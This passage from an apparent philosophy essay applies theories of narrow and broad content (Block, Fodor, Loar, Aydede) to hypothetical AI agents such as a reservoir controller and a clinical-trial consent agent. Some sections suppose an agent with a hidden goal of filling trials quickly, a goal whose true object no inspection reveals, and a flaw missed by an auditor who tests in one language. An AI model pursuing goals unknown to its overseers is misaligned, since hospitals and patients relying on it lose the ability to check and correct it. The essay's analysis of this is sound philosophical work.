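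The two reservoir agents have the same short-armed roles but different long-armed ones, because one agent's readings come from H2O and the other's from XYZ. So Harman can explain why their goals differ without adding anything to the theory. Block tests this with a traveller from Earth whose spaceship lands in a sea of XYZ on Twin Earth. Not knowing the difference, the traveller radios home, "Surrounded by water". The traveller is seeing and swimming in XYZ, so if the role of "water" depended on the speaker's current surroundings, the message would be true. But Harman agreed with Putnam that it is false. He therefore said that a role depends on the normal context of a word's use, which for this speaker is Earth. By the same reasoning, the Earth-built agent's goal would still be about H2O after a town on Twin Earth bought it.

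Putnam also gave the case of his own word "elm". He knew the same things about elms as about beeches, apart from their names, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Nothing in his own thinking explains this, so Harman counted the word's role in the minds of experts who can tell the trees apart as part of its role for Putnam. Similarly, the role of "consent" for the consent agent would extend into the minds of doctors and lawyers, and its role for the agent's duplicate would extend into the minds of different doctors and lawyers.

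Block objects that philosophers use normal contexts and experts to build theories of reference. He asks how Harman would explain that I can refer to Aristotle after overhearing you talk about him, even if I misunderstood most of what you said. Harman would have to extend the role of my word through you and your sources back to ancient Greece, and a causal theory of reference describes that kind of chain. Removing the part of the role that lies outside my skin leaves Block's short-armed role, and the removed part is a theory of reference. Block concludes that his theory and Harman's differ only in words unless Harman can show that this outer part is something else.

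The charge is convincing in these cases, since Block and Harman agree about what every speaker refers to. But it assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. The reservoir agent has one because its engineers specified which signals go in and out. The boundary is less clear for an agent that stores its plans in a file and reads them back each morning. Two systems with the same program but different files are duplicates with the same short-armed roles if the file is outside the agent, but they are not duplicates if it is inside. Harman can leave open whether the file is part of the agent, but someone who wants narrow content has to decide.

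### The two factors of a goal

A two-factor theory divides meaning into an inner part, the short-armed role, and an outer part, reference or truth conditions. This division provides an answer to an early objection of Fodor's. Procedural semanticists had written as if the meaning of a sentence were a set of instructions for handling symbols. Fodor compared this to saying that "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means "find out whether the sentence 'Napoleon won at Waterloo' is in a certain volume in the New York Public Library". In that case, he pointed out, the question wouldn't be about Napoleon. Block replies that the outer factor, not the inner one, is supposed to determine what a sentence is about.

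We need both factors because each can vary while the other stays the same. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same truth condition, since there is only one man, but someone who doesn't know this will reason differently with the two sentences. The twins on Earth and Twin Earth reason in the same way with the same sentence, but its truth condition is different for each of them.

Field, Colin McGinn, Brian Loar and Block all defended versions of the two-factor theory around 1980. Field combined his probabilities with an account of reference. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, explains how McGinn's version differs from Block's. McGinn thought that mental representations both guide behaviour and stand for things in the environment, so he treated content as an ordered pair of a truth condition and a conceptual role. Block was more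 cautious. He called the factors aspects or determinants of meaning, without claiming that either is a kind of meaning by itself, and he left open how the outer factor works.

The inner factor of the reservoir agent's goal is how the agent turns low readings into commands to open the inlet, high readings into commands to close it, and weather forecasts into plans. The outer factor is the goal's satisfaction condition, that the reservoir is full of H2O. The duplicate's goal has the same inner factor, but its satisfaction condition is that the reservoir is full of XYZ.

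The inner factor of the consent agent's goal is its habits of turning away patients who have not signed, removing those who withdraw, and disregarding signatures made under threat. If the agent defers, the inner factor also includes revising these habits when the ethics board objects. On Burge's account, the satisfaction condition is that everyone the agent enrols has consented, which requires that they understood the risks. The duplicate has the same habits, but its goal requires only willing signatures. Block considers two ways of fitting such social differences into the theory, either of which would give these verdicts. The causal chain that gives the agent's word its reference might run through people who know more about consent, or there might be a third, social factor.

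The theory also clarifies what it means to share a goal. Fodor observed that a blind person can share a sighted person's concept of water, though they recognise it differently. He thought their common connection to water was what mattered, and Block largely agrees, since reference is one of his factors. Suppose one reservoir agent measures the water level by sonar and another uses a float gauge. Both have goals about H2O, so they share a goal in the outer sense, but they won't respond alike when the float jams. To predict how each will respond to a fault, we have to compare their inner roles.

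### Can the two factors come apart?

If the two factors can vary independently, any role might go with any truth condition. Fodor presented this problem in *Psychosemantics* as a contradiction. Twin Oscar's thought "water is wet" is true because XYZ is wet, since XYZ causes it. But the thought has the same role as Oscar's, and Oscar's is true only if H2O is wet. Twin Oscar's thought therefore seems to have two incompatible truth conditions. Fodor added that the theory would allow a thought to get the truth condition "dogs are animals" from its causes and "grass is purple" from its role.

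Senor replies that neither Block nor McGinn believes that a conceptual role supplies a truth condition. He agrees that a theory in which both factors supplied truth conditions would be hopeless. If the two conditions differed, it would be unclear whether both had to hold for the thought to be true or only one, and if they were always the same, there would be no reason to have two factors. On the theory Block and McGinn hold, Twin Oscar's thought has only the truth condition that comes from its connection with XYZ, so the contradiction does not arise.

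In 1992 Fodor and Ernest LePore gave a version that this reply does not answer. According to Block, they asked what glues the two factors together. Suppose that a sentence played the same part in reasoning as "water is greenish", but that its truth depended only on whether 3 is prime. The theory appears to permit such a sentence. The sentence would have a single truth condition, so it involves no contradiction, but it seems absurd.

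We can construct the same case for a goal. Suppose the consent agent has a second goal, labeled "keep the patients safe". The agent calls a doctor when a patient's pulse drops, weighs side effects against benefits, and argues against a schedule that would leave the ward without a nurse. The goal plays the role in its reasoning that concern for patients would. But suppose the goal's satisfaction condition is that the tide is high in Boston. The agent would still call doctors, so our predictions about the ward would be as good as before. Yet it would achieve its goal twice a day even if every patient died, and nobody could discover this by inspecting its reasoning. If such a case is possible, the role a goal plays inside an agent puts no limit on what the goal is about.

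In reply to Fodor and LePore, Block says that conceptual role semantics doesn't restrict which roles go with which truth conditions. He adds that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions can ask how they are connected, whether or not they regard the two as factors of meaning. His reply is fair, since an opponent of the theory has no better explanation of why the agent's goal isn't about tides. But it gives us no reason to treat the agent's reasoning about patients as evidence that its goal concerns patients.

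Block had given a more useful answer in 1986, arguing that the inner role of a term determines how it refers, though not what it refers to. Kripke had asked us to imagine that Moses did none of the things the Bible describes, and was a travelling fig merchant who made up the stories. Most people say that Moses would then not have done those things. If we used "Moses" as short for "whoever did those things", we would say instead that Moses never existed. Block takes this difference to reflect the role of names in our thinking. Because names have this role, a causal theory of reference is true of them, so which person a name refers to depends on the surroundings. A role therefore determines a function that gives a term's reference in each context. For "water", the function gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

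This does rule out the strangest combinations. The agent treats the readings on its monitors as evidence about something else. It checks an odd reading against another instrument, and it doesn't regard editing the record as a way to make a patient safe. If a causal theory is right about a state with this role, the state refers to whatever normally produces the readings, which in a hospital is the patients. The number 3 doesn't produce readings anywhere, so no context yields a goal about prime numbers. The state could refer to the tide only where the tide drove the monitors.

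But some of the remaining contexts are ordinary. Suppose engineers trained the agent entirely on a simulated ward, where a program generated all the readings. By the same reasoning on which the traveller's "water" still refers to H2O, the agent's goal would be about the simulated patients, and would remain so for some time after the agent started work in a real hospital. (An agent that learned its words from human writing might inherit their reference from the writers, which would change the verdict.) So on Block's own answer, an agent could have the inner role of concern for patients while its goal was about something else. The agent would be just as helpful on the ward, since it would respond to the readings in the same way, but the claim that its goal is the same as the doctors' would be false.

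Block's answer also requires that the role be rich enough to determine a function. He could find out how "Moses" works by considering what we would say about an imaginary case, though he warns that other things influence such reactions too. For example, philosophers once felt that "I just drank a glass of H2O" was semantically wrong, probably because it mixes scientific and everyday vocabulary. The reservoir agent may have no such reactions. Its role could then fit a function that gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth as well as it fits one that gives "any watery liquid" on both. If nothing in the agent favours one function over the other, its role doesn't fix what its goal would be about in each context, and Block's answer does not apply to it.

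### Is a role a kind of content?

Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction" for assuming that if you remove meaning's relation to the world and to other speakers, what is left is still something semantic. But if you take the colour away from redness, you don't get colourless redness. Stephen Stich made a similar comparison with a president who has lost office and so is no longer a president.

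Block thinks that whether narrow content counts as a kind of content is merely a verbal issue. When one person hits another, the attacker moves his fist, and we can study that movement without calling it a kind of hitting. Narrow content is related to ordinary content as the movement is related to the hitting. Readers who dislike the name can say "narrow determinant of meaning" instead. If meaning does have two factors, Block thinks both belong to semantics even if they are unlike what we ordinarily call meaning, just as electrons belong to the study of matter although they aren't solid. He thinks the case for including the inner factor is particularly strong because it determines the function from contexts to references.

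Whether we call roles a kind of content makes little difference to prediction, which on Egan's view needs no content. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if roles are not a kind of content, they do not satisfy all of the original reasons for wanting narrow content. A goal's content was supposed to be what the goal is a goal of. A function that gives a satisfaction condition for each context is not itself a satisfaction condition, so to work out what would fulfil the reservoir agent's goal, we need to know where the agent learned to do its job as well as its role.

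## Fodor's function from contexts to contents (1982–1994)

Block used a term's role to explain why it refers to different things in different contexts. Other philosophers identified narrow content with the function from contexts to contents itself, regardless of what inside the thinker produces it. On this proposal, the two reservoir agents share that function.

The word "I" is the model for this function. When Oscar says "I am thirsty", what he says is true if Oscar is thirsty, and when Twin Oscar says it, it is true if Twin Oscar is thirsty, but both follow the rule that "I" refers to the speaker. The philosopher David Kaplan called such a rule the word's character, and distinguished it from the word's content on a particular occasion. You can know the character without knowing the content. For example, if you find an unsigned note that reads "I owe you ten pounds", you understand every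 word but don't know who owes the money.

"Water" is not quite like "I", since, as Burge objected, its reference does not shift when the speaker travels. Stephen White dealt with this in 1982 by separating two contexts that coincide for most of us: the context in which a thinker acquired a concept and the context in which the thinker now uses it. White's "partial character" takes them one at a time:

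P(a)(o) = b

Here a is the context of acquisition, o is the context of use (White's "context of occurrence"), and b is a broad content. Applying P to a gives an ordinary character, and applying that character to o gives a content. The content of "I" depends only on the context of use. With "water", the context of acquisition determines which liquid the word refers to, and the reference then stays the same in every context of use.

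Fodor's version in *Psychosemantics* (1987) has a single step:

N(c) = b

Two thoughts have the same narrow content if their functions give the same value for every context c. Fodor thinks that twins meet this condition because their brains are alike, so if he were in his twin's context, his "water" thoughts would be about XYZ if and only if his twin's are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the two versions agree if a context includes both the thinker's history and present surroundings, so that N(a, o) = P(a)(o).

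For a goal, the value of the function is a satisfaction condition. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, writes such functions out as sets of ordered pairs. The set for the reservoir agent would begin like this:

{⟨Earth, the reservoir is full of H2O⟩, ⟨Twin Earth, the reservoir is full of XYZ⟩, …}

The function is partial, meaning it has no value for some contexts. For instance, it might have none for a planet without liquids.

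### Training or deployment?

Engineers might have trained the reservoir agent in an environment with H2O or one with XYZ, and might have deployed it in either. The table shows what the agent's goal is about if the training environment determines its content, and what it is about if the deployment environment does. It also shows whether a reservoir full of the local liquid fulfils the goal in each case.

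| Trained among | Deployed among | Goal if training counts | Fulfilled? | Goal if deployment counts | Fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | full of H2O | yes | full of H2O | yes |
| H2O | XYZ | full of H2O | no | full of XYZ | yes |
| XYZ | H2O | full of XYZ | no | full of H2O | yes |
| XYZ | XYZ | full of XYZ | yes | full of XYZ | yes |

The agent has the same weights in every row. The two ways of choosing the context disagree only in the middle rows, where someone has moved the agent. If the training context counts, then, as before, the town that bought an Earth-built agent has a full reservoir, but the agent hasn't achieved its goal. If the deployment context counts, the agent achieves its goal as soon as the reservoir is full, but shipping the agent changed its goal without changing its weights. So the seller can't truthfully tell the town both that the agent still has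 the goal it had on Earth and that filling the reservoir with the local liquid will achieve it.

With people, we usually determine a concept's content by the context in which they acquired it, so Oscar would at first go on thinking about water after a trip to Twin Earth. The question seldom comes up because people mostly use their concepts in surroundings like those where they acquired them. But AI developers routinely separate the context of acquisition from the context of use by training a system, fixing its weights and installing it somewhere else.

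Philosophers who write about AI disagree over which context matters. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, describes the influential view as one on which the relevant context is training, and attributes versions of it to Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein. Their view adapts a theory about animals. On that theory, if a brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and so represents flies. For AI systems, training can play the part of natural selection. If it favoured an inner state because the state carried information about some feature of the world, the state represents that feature.

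According to the abstract, we should look at use instead. AI systems are artefacts, and a system's "deployment function" is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the function of the whole system. Hurshman had objected in 2024 that engineers know too little about a neural network's components to intend anything for them. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because this contributed to what the concrete was for. The abstract's main reason for preferring deployment functions is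 that researchers who look inside AI systems want to predict and prevent failures in the tasks we now use the systems for, which may differ from what training rewarded.

Suppose training rewarded the consent agent whenever a patient's file contained a willing signature. If training determines what the agent's inner "consent" state represents, the state represents willing signatures, so the agent is right about the patient who signed believing the trial drug was a proven cure. If deployment determines it, the state represents consent, because the hospital uses the agent to enrol only people who have consented. The agent has then misrepresented the patient. The ethics board would find the second description more useful because it identifies an error.

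But deployment functions are a poor guide to whether an agent has a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose some state inside the consent agent steers it towards filling the trial quickly, which undermines consent. This state contributes nothing to what the hospital uses the agent for, so it has no deployment function, and we can't use the account to work out what the state is about. We might be able to work that out from the agent's training history, for example if it received higher rewards for full trials. (The abstract covers what inner states represent and does not discuss goals.)

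Deployment functions also depend on what people intend, and people may have a liquid other than the local one in mind. If a crew from Earth installed the reservoir agent on Twin Earth without noticing the XYZ, they would be using it to keep the reservoir full of H2O. The agent's goal would then be about H2O even though deployment counts, and the last "yes" in the table's second row would become a "no".

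### Can anyone put a narrow content into words?

Fodor suspected that what really bothers people about narrow content is that we can't say what a narrow content is. When Oscar and Twin Oscar say "Water is wet", they can't both be thinking that water is wet, because Twin Oscar has no thoughts about water, nor that XYZ is wet, because Oscar has none about XYZ. English sentences have broad contents, so none seems able to express what the twins share. Fodor called narrow content "radically inexpressible".

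A description such as "the clear liquid around here" doesn't avoid the problem, because "liquid" may have a broad content too. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block imagines a planet where people use "water" for H2O, as we do, but H2O is very rare and most of what they call "liquids" are granular solids that look like liquids. When they say "Water is a liquid", they say something false.

Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, explains why this would be a serious problem for Fodor. Psychologists were supposed to use narrow content to state their laws, and they can't state laws about something they can't express. Fodor's answer was that we can "sneak up" on a narrow content by mentioning a sentence. For example, we can talk about the content that both twins express with "Water is wet", although we can't express it ourselves.

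Aydede thinks we can do better. If a narrow content is a set of pairs, we can say what it is by giving the pairs. Aydede adds that the head contains a state with certain dispositions, not the set itself, and that we classify the state by the set that goes with it. The pairs given earlier for the reservoir agent are the beginning of such a description in ordinary English. Nobody could list every context, but we can describe many functions that we can't write out in full, so the charge of inexpressibility does not seem to be a serious problem for the theory.

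Stich and Valerie Walker proposed a more convenient notation that uses square brackets. Someone believes [water is wet] if they believe that water is wet or are a duplicate of someone who does. We can use the same notation for goals and say that both reservoir agents have the goal [the reservoir is full of water].

The notation can describe one mental state in two ways. In Stich's example, people in the south of a country make pots from aluminium, while northerners make them from molybdenum, which they call "aluminum". Southern Sam and his northern duplicate know almost nothing else about these metals. Under the notation, each believes both [pots are typically made of aluminium] and [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich sees nothing wrong with this, since the brackets are designed to extend our ordinary descriptions to duplicates.

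Curtis Brown pointed out a worse consequence in 1993. By definition, everyone who shares a broad content also shares the bracketed content. A chemist and Oscar both believe that water is wet, so they both believe [water is wet], however differently they think about water. But narrow content was supposed to explain why people whose thoughts are about the same things can reason and behave differently.

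Stich had already used this feature against Fodor. Suppose a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both now believe [there is a fat cat in the room]. But many sights and sounds that would have given Stich that belief could not have given it to Keller, so a law about what causes the belief would be true of only one of them. Stich recommends classifying inner states by their "fat syntax", the pattern of their causal links with stimuli, behaviour and each other, without mentioning content. The reservoir agents that measure the level by sonar and by float gauge raise the same difficulty, because they share the bracketed goal but respond differently when the float jams.

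Kenneth Taylor replied on Fodor's behalf that the brackets are not Fodor's theory. If a narrow content is a function, then Keller's belief and Stich's have different narrow contents as long as their broad contents would differ in some context. Suppose thick foam covers the reservoirs on some planet. A sonar signal might bounce off the foam while a float sinks through it, so an agent trained there with sonar might end up with a goal about foam. The two agents' functions would then differ, as Taylor's reply requires.

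Stich answered that he didn't know how to imagine himself in Keller's context, or whether he would have to share her disabilities or her whole biography. He also warned that if her function differs from his, so will the function of anyone who differs from him less dramatically, until only duplicates share a narrow content. This problem is more serious than Brown's, which affects only the notation. To say that two AI systems share a goal, we need a way of classifying goals that groups some non-duplicate systems together and separates others. The brackets group together all systems with the same broad goal, while the functions may separate any two that aren't duplicates.

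### Which function does a state have?

Fodor's definition specifies what kind of thing a narrow content is, but not how to find the narrow content of a particular state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any function from contexts to contents seems to qualify, including many that could not be the content of any mental state. If we restrict ourselves to functions that a mind could somehow implement, we seem to be interested in the procedure inside the thinker rather than the function.

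For the reservoir agent, at least three functions are serious candidates. With a for the training context and o for the deployment context, they are:

- N₁(a, o) = the reservoir is full of the watery liquid found at a
- N₂(a, o) = the reservoir is full of the watery liquid found at o
- N₃(a, o) = the reservoir is full of some watery liquid or other

N₁ and N₂ produce the two halves of the table. N₃ gives the same goal in every context, so the goal's content would not depend on the agent's surroundings. The agent would issue the same commands under all three functions, and, unlike Oscar, it may have no reactions to imaginary cases that could help us choose between them.

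Fodor later offered a way of working out the function, in a 1991 reply to Block quoted by Aydede. We imagine moving someone's concept of a dog, together with the mechanisms that make it respond to dogs, from world to world. The concept will correlate with dogs on Earth and with twin-dogs on Twin Earth. Its narrow content is the set of pairs matching each world with what the concept correlates with there. Taken literally, this procedure makes the deployment environment the relevant context. If we move the trained reservoir agent to Twin Earth, its states will correlate with levels of XYZ from the first day, so its goal there would be about XYZ. For Oscar to still think about water after the trip, we would have to imagine him growing up in each world instead. Fodor's procedure therefore gives an answer for the reservoir agent only after we have decided whether to move it before or after training.

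### Beer, whiskey and what an agent learns

Block's objection concerns what happens to narrow content when someone learns something. He published a short version in "What Narrow Content Is Not" (1991) and a fuller one in *An Argument for Holism* (1995). The fuller version adapts Putnam's story about a country called Ruritania, where "grug" means beer in one part and whiskey in the other. Bruce lives in the beer part and Walter in the whiskey part. When they are ten they are duplicates, and all they know about grug is that it is a brownish liquid that grown-ups drink on social occasions and that it makes them act funny.

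By the age of twelve, Bruce has learned that grug is cheap, comes in small cans and makes people very drunk if they have more than six. Walter has learned that grug is expensive, comes in litre bottles and knocks you out after one glass. Each of them has also learned how people use the word in the other part of the country. The argument goes as follows:

1. At ten, Bruce's "grug" and Walter's "grug" have the same narrow content, because the boys are duplicates.
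2. At twelve, Bruce's own "grug" and the foreign "grug" have different narrow contents for him. Otherwise he would contradict himself by thinking that one is cheap and the other is expensive.
3. At twelve, the foreign "grug" has the same narrow content for Bruce as Walter's own "grug" has for Walter. They associate the same beliefs with it, except about whose word it is.
4. So at twelve, Bruce's own "grug" and Walter's own "grug" have different narrow contents.
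5. So the narrow content of at least one boy's word has changed since he was ten. The two cases are alike, so both have changed.

Block concludes that any substantial new information changes narrow content, and thinks that reading a newspaper could be enough to do it.

Fodor had answered Putnam's original version by saying that learning what a thing really is changes one's narrow concept of it, but learning other facts about it does not. Block designed the new version to avoid this answer. What beer really is has to do with malt, hops and fermentation, and what whiskey really is with distilled grain, but the boys learned about prices and containers instead.

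The mapping theory could explain such a change. When Bruce is ten, the function for the state in his head maps one part of Ruritania to beer and the other to whiskey. By the time he is twelve, the state is associated with small cans and low prices. A boy who grew up among people who used "grug" for whiskey would be unlikely to have a state like that, so the function may no longer have a value for the whiskey part. Stich describes a similar case, in which an expert can tell aluminium from molybdenum by sight and touch and knows that the local pots are molybdenum. A duplicate surrounded by aluminium pots would have a belief so out of place that it would probably have no broad content.

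If this is right, an agent's function covers fewer contexts as the agent learns more. A system that has read a library of chemistry could not have reached its current state on a planet of XYZ, so the narrow content of its goal nearly determines the broad content. But narrow content then becomes a poor basis for claiming that a goal has persisted. After a month, the consent agent may have learned as much about how its hospital handles consent forms as Bruce learned about beer. By Block's argument, its goal would then have a new narrow content, even though it still turned away every patient who hadn't signed.

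The philosopher Hartry Field had independently worked out a similar argument. Instead of accepting the conclusion, he rejected the assumption that sameness of narrow content is the same relation between two people as it is within one person. Block thinks that if Field is right, there is more than one kind of narrow content. It would then be less alarming that narrow content changes so easily, but we would have to say which kind we meant each time we claimed that an agent had kept its goal.

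### Why Fodor changed his mind

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor decided that psychology needs only broad content. By then he held that content is information, which means roughly that a symbol in the mind means whatever the laws of nature connect it with. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe how this left him needing to explain why computation and content should vary together. He still thought that mental processes are computations, which depend only on what is inside the head, but information is a relation to things outside it. Narrow content had not raised this problem, because it can't vary while the inner states stay the same.

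Fodor's new view was that a thought's broad content and its computational properties need only correlate reliably. Something can look like a dollar bill without being one, but this is rare because the police catch counterfeiters. He argued that Twin Earth doesn't threaten this kind of reliability, because the laws of nature rule out a substance like XYZ. He accepted that milder cases occur, such as the two minerals that people call "jade". But he regarded these as accidents, and thought that a psychology that ignored what such twins have in common would miss nothing important.

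Brook and Stainton point out that Fodor promised mechanisms, like the police, that keep content and computation together, but for Twin Earth he only gave a reason to think that none is needed. They also think he underrated the appeal of narrow content. Our thoughts seem to keep their contents wherever we go, and we seem to know those contents in a way that would be odd if they depended on our surroundings.

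Aydede's stronger objection is that Fodor's new theory doesn't give twins different contents. Suppose XYZ is possible, and imagine two communities in different parts of a wood, before modern chemistry. One has only H2O, the other has only XYZ, and nobody can cross between them. Smith lives in the first community and Twin Smith in the second. Each would apply the same inner symbol to either liquid, so the theory has to explain what makes Smith's symbol mean only H2O.

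Fodor suggested that Smith could never really come across XYZ. Aydede asks what "really" means here. Could Smith really come across XYZ if there were a pass through the mountains but a taboo kept everyone from using it, or if people would be able to cross in twenty generations? Fodor's suggestion also conflicts with his account of "unicorn". He held that this symbol means unicorns because of what would happen if there were any, although nobody could really come across one.

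Fodor's other suggestion was that Smith applies the symbol to XYZ only because he applies it to H2O, and not the other way round. If Smith could tell the liquids apart, he would keep applying it to H2O but stop applying it to XYZ. Aydede replies that a Smith who could tell them apart would have learned some chemistry and would no longer have Smith's current dispositions. If we hold those dispositions fixed, neither use is more dependent than the other, so the symbol means "H2O or XYZ" for both twins.

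On this account, both reservoir agents have the goal that the reservoir is full of either H2O or XYZ. Aydede points out that this content depends only on what is inside the agent, and that it amounts to the values of Fodor's old function joined by "or". If Aydede is right, Fodor rejected narrow content in 1994 while holding a theory that still provided it.

Aydede doesn't regard this as a defect, and thinks we can have a more local kind of content as well. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this direction slopes downwards, so it leads them away from the surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. If we consider how the bacteria would behave anywhere on Earth, the magnets carry information about magnetic north, since in the southern hemisphere they would lead the bacteria up to the surface and kill them. If we consider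 only northern seas, we can equally well say that the magnets carry information about oxygen-free water. Aydede thinks the range of environments we should consider depends on what we want to explain. The operator of a single dam can reasonably say that the reservoir agent's goal is about the liquid behind that dam, while someone who has to predict what the agent would do at any site needs the wider description.

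Fodor's claim that twin cases are rare accidents was about people, and it is much less plausible for AI systems. Engineers build simulated hospital wards so that a system will get the same readings it would get from a real ward. The Claude incidents arose from a mix-up between a simulation and the real internet. Safety tests have to cover such mix-ups, so a psychology of AI systems can't dismiss them as accidents.

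## Loar's psychological and social content (1988–2003)

Fodor's narrow contents were hard to put into words because English sentences express broad ones. Brian Loar thought we should expect this. In "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988), he argued that Burge had discovered something about how we report beliefs and desires, but not about what explains reasoning and action. When we say "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his ankles", the words after "that" mean what Bert's community means by them. These words report what Loar called the belief's social content. The belief's psychological content is whatever distinguishes it from other beliefs when we explain how Bert reasons and acts.

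Bert is Loar's name for Burge's patient. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, sets out two principles that Loar found behind Burge's argument:

- (A) If the same "that"-clause truly reports two beliefs, then, other things being equal, they have the same psychological content.
- (B) If two beliefs require different "that"-clauses, they have different psychological contents.

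Both principles imply that psychological content can't be conceptual role. Bert and his doctor both believe that Bert has arthritis in his ankles, but the belief plays a different role for each of them, because only Bert thinks the disease can spread to his thigh. (A) implies that their beliefs still have the same content. The belief of Bert's duplicate in the other community plays the same role as Bert's but has to be reported differently, so (B) implies that its content is different. Loar agreed with Burge about which reports are true but rejected both principles.

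### One clause for two contents

Loar's argument against (A) starts from a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1979. Pierre, who lives in France, hears about a city called Londres and forms a belief that he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he visits London, sees only a shabby part, and doesn't realise that the city is Londres. He says "London is not pretty", without giving up his earlier opinion. So Pierre seems to believe both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. But he hasn't made a mistake in logic, and he couldn't discover the contradiction just by thinking harder.

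In Loar's version of the story, Pierre instead sees an attractive part of London and says "London is pretty". He now has two beliefs, but we would report both by saying that Pierre believes that London is pretty. After a bad day in London, he might give up one of them and still plan a holiday in Londres.

The same thing can happen with general words. Paul, an English speaker, learns to recognise cats under the name "chats". He also learns about animals called "cats", without realising they are the same animals. He believes that all chats have tails and that all cats have tails. We would report both beliefs in the same words, but Paul could change his mind about one and not the other.

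In another of Loar's cases, Paul thinks that he has a disease called "arthrite" in his thigh and ankles, and that he also has arthritis in his ankles. The sentence "Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" reports both of his beliefs about his ankles. If a doctor convinced him that the arthritis had cleared up, he would still want treatment for the arthrite. Loar concludes that Bert's belief and the doctor's can differ in the same way, even though the same clause reports both. Segal has used the same argument and credits Loar.

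This last step moves from comparing two beliefs held by one person to comparing the beliefs of two people, and Davies reports an objection to it that Derk Pereboom made in 1995. Suppose an Englishman and a Frenchman have exactly matching beliefs about the disease, apart from the language. If the Englishman visited France and learned the word "arthrite", he might at first think there were two diseases, and be surprised to learn that there was only one. It would be wrong to infer that the two men had been thinking of the disease differently. Davies maintains that their concepts do differ, but Pereboom seems to be right that one person's surprise is not a test of whether two people's concepts differ. Loar's conclusion about Bert doesn't depend on surprise, however, because Bert and the doctor would also act differently. If both had syringes of cortisone, as Davies imagines, the doctor would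 inject only Bert's ankles, while Bert would inject his thigh too.

### Two clauses for one content

Loar argues against (B) using Burge's own example of Bert and his duplicate. Describing their beliefs requires different "that"-clauses, one about arthritis and the other about what Davies calls "tharthritis". But if someone gives each man an ointment for the complaint, both will rub it on their thighs, and for the same reasons. The difference between their communities has not yet affected how either man thinks, so Loar concludes that their beliefs have the same psychological content.

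A critic could accept all this and still object that Loar has only described roles, which may not be a kind of content. Loar's answer, as Balog explains in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, is that whatever appears to be content from an unconfused perspective is content. When Paul reflects on his beliefs about chats and cats, they seem to him to be about different things, and he would not describe the difference as one between two mechanisms in his head. Loar also held that we understand other people by projecting our understanding of ourselves onto them.

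Neither idea transfers easily to an AI system. It is unclear whether the consent agent has a perspective from which anything appears to it, and projection could mislead us. If a member of the ethics board imagined wanting to enrol only those who consent, she would imagine caring whether patients understood the risks. She would then expect the agent to check whether they did, but it doesn't. A safer way to find the agent's psychological content would be to examine what leads it to classify a patient as consenting and what it does as a result.

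### Realization conditions

If Bert and his duplicate share a content, it should specify how the world would have to be. It can't be the truth condition of their beliefs, because their beliefs have different truth conditions. Loar suggested that it could be a realization condition, although Balog notes that he did not fully endorse the idea. A thought's realization conditions are the situations in which it would be true and the thinker would not be under any misconception.

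Loar imagines reading in a diary that Bert is going to the doctor because he has arthritis in his thigh, without knowing how people in Bert's community use the word "arthritis". Whichever community he belongs to, we can work out how things would be if he were right about everything. There would be an ailment called "arthritis" that affects muscles as well as joints, and he would have it in his thigh.

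Words like "today" and "I" require a further step. Loar imagines finding a diary page with the date torn off. The writer says that it is hot and sunny today and that they phoned Maria to invite her to the beach. We don't know which day's weather would make the first remark true, but we understand why the writer phoned. We can state the condition and leave the day open. A context-indeterminate realization condition combines the two ideas. If a torn page reads "My arthritis has spread to my thigh today", its condition is that the writer, whoever that is, has an ailment of joints and muscles that reached the writer's thigh on the day of writing. The condition would be the same whether Bert or his duplicate wrote the page.

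This resembles Fodor's function from contexts to contents, but its values differ. As Balog explains, Fodor's function, applied to Bert's concept in our world, gives the disease that doctors here call arthritis, which occurs only in joints. Loar's gives a disease of joints and muscles, which is what the concept would stand for if Bert's conception were accurate.

In 1987, Loar also published an objection to functions like Fodor's. He thought that "gin is delicious" and "vodka is delicious" would have the same function, because each would pick out whatever liquid had caused the thought in a certain way, even though someone can think one without thinking the other. Balog replies that it is unclear why the function should contain so little. If a person's concept includes a description of the liquid, the functions for gin and vodka may differ. The functions proposed for the reservoir agent avoid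 Loar's objection because they specify a watery liquid, not just any liquid, at the start of the causal chain.

### What the consent agent wants

In the social sense, the consent agent wants to enrol only people who consent, and consent requires understanding the risks. This assumes that the agent can have social content, which depends on whether a machine can defer. In the psychological sense, it wants to enrol only people who have signed willingly beforehand and haven't withdrawn. An overseer who says "it wants consent" is reporting the social content. The table compares the agent with its duplicate and with a doctor on the ethics board, using the case of a patient who signs willingly but thinks the trial drug is a proven cure.

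| | What an overseer can truly report | Enrols this patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent agent | "It wants to enrol only those who consent" | yes |
| Doctor on the board | "She wants to enrol only those who consent" | no |
| Duplicate | "It wants to enrol only those who sign willingly" | yes |

The overseer's report groups the agent with the doctor. The report can be true and still mislead the hospital, because psychological content predicts whom each will enrol, and it groups the agent with its duplicate.

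Loar's bilingual cases suggest how this could happen within a single system. Suppose the agent works in London and Paris. It has learned from French protocols that *consentement* requires patients to explain the risks in their own words, but from English forms it has learned only that "consent" requires a willing signature. It has never connected the two. "It wants consent" would then correctly describe both goals, but the agent would ask only the patients in Paris to explain the risks, and an auditor who tested it only in French would find nothing wrong.

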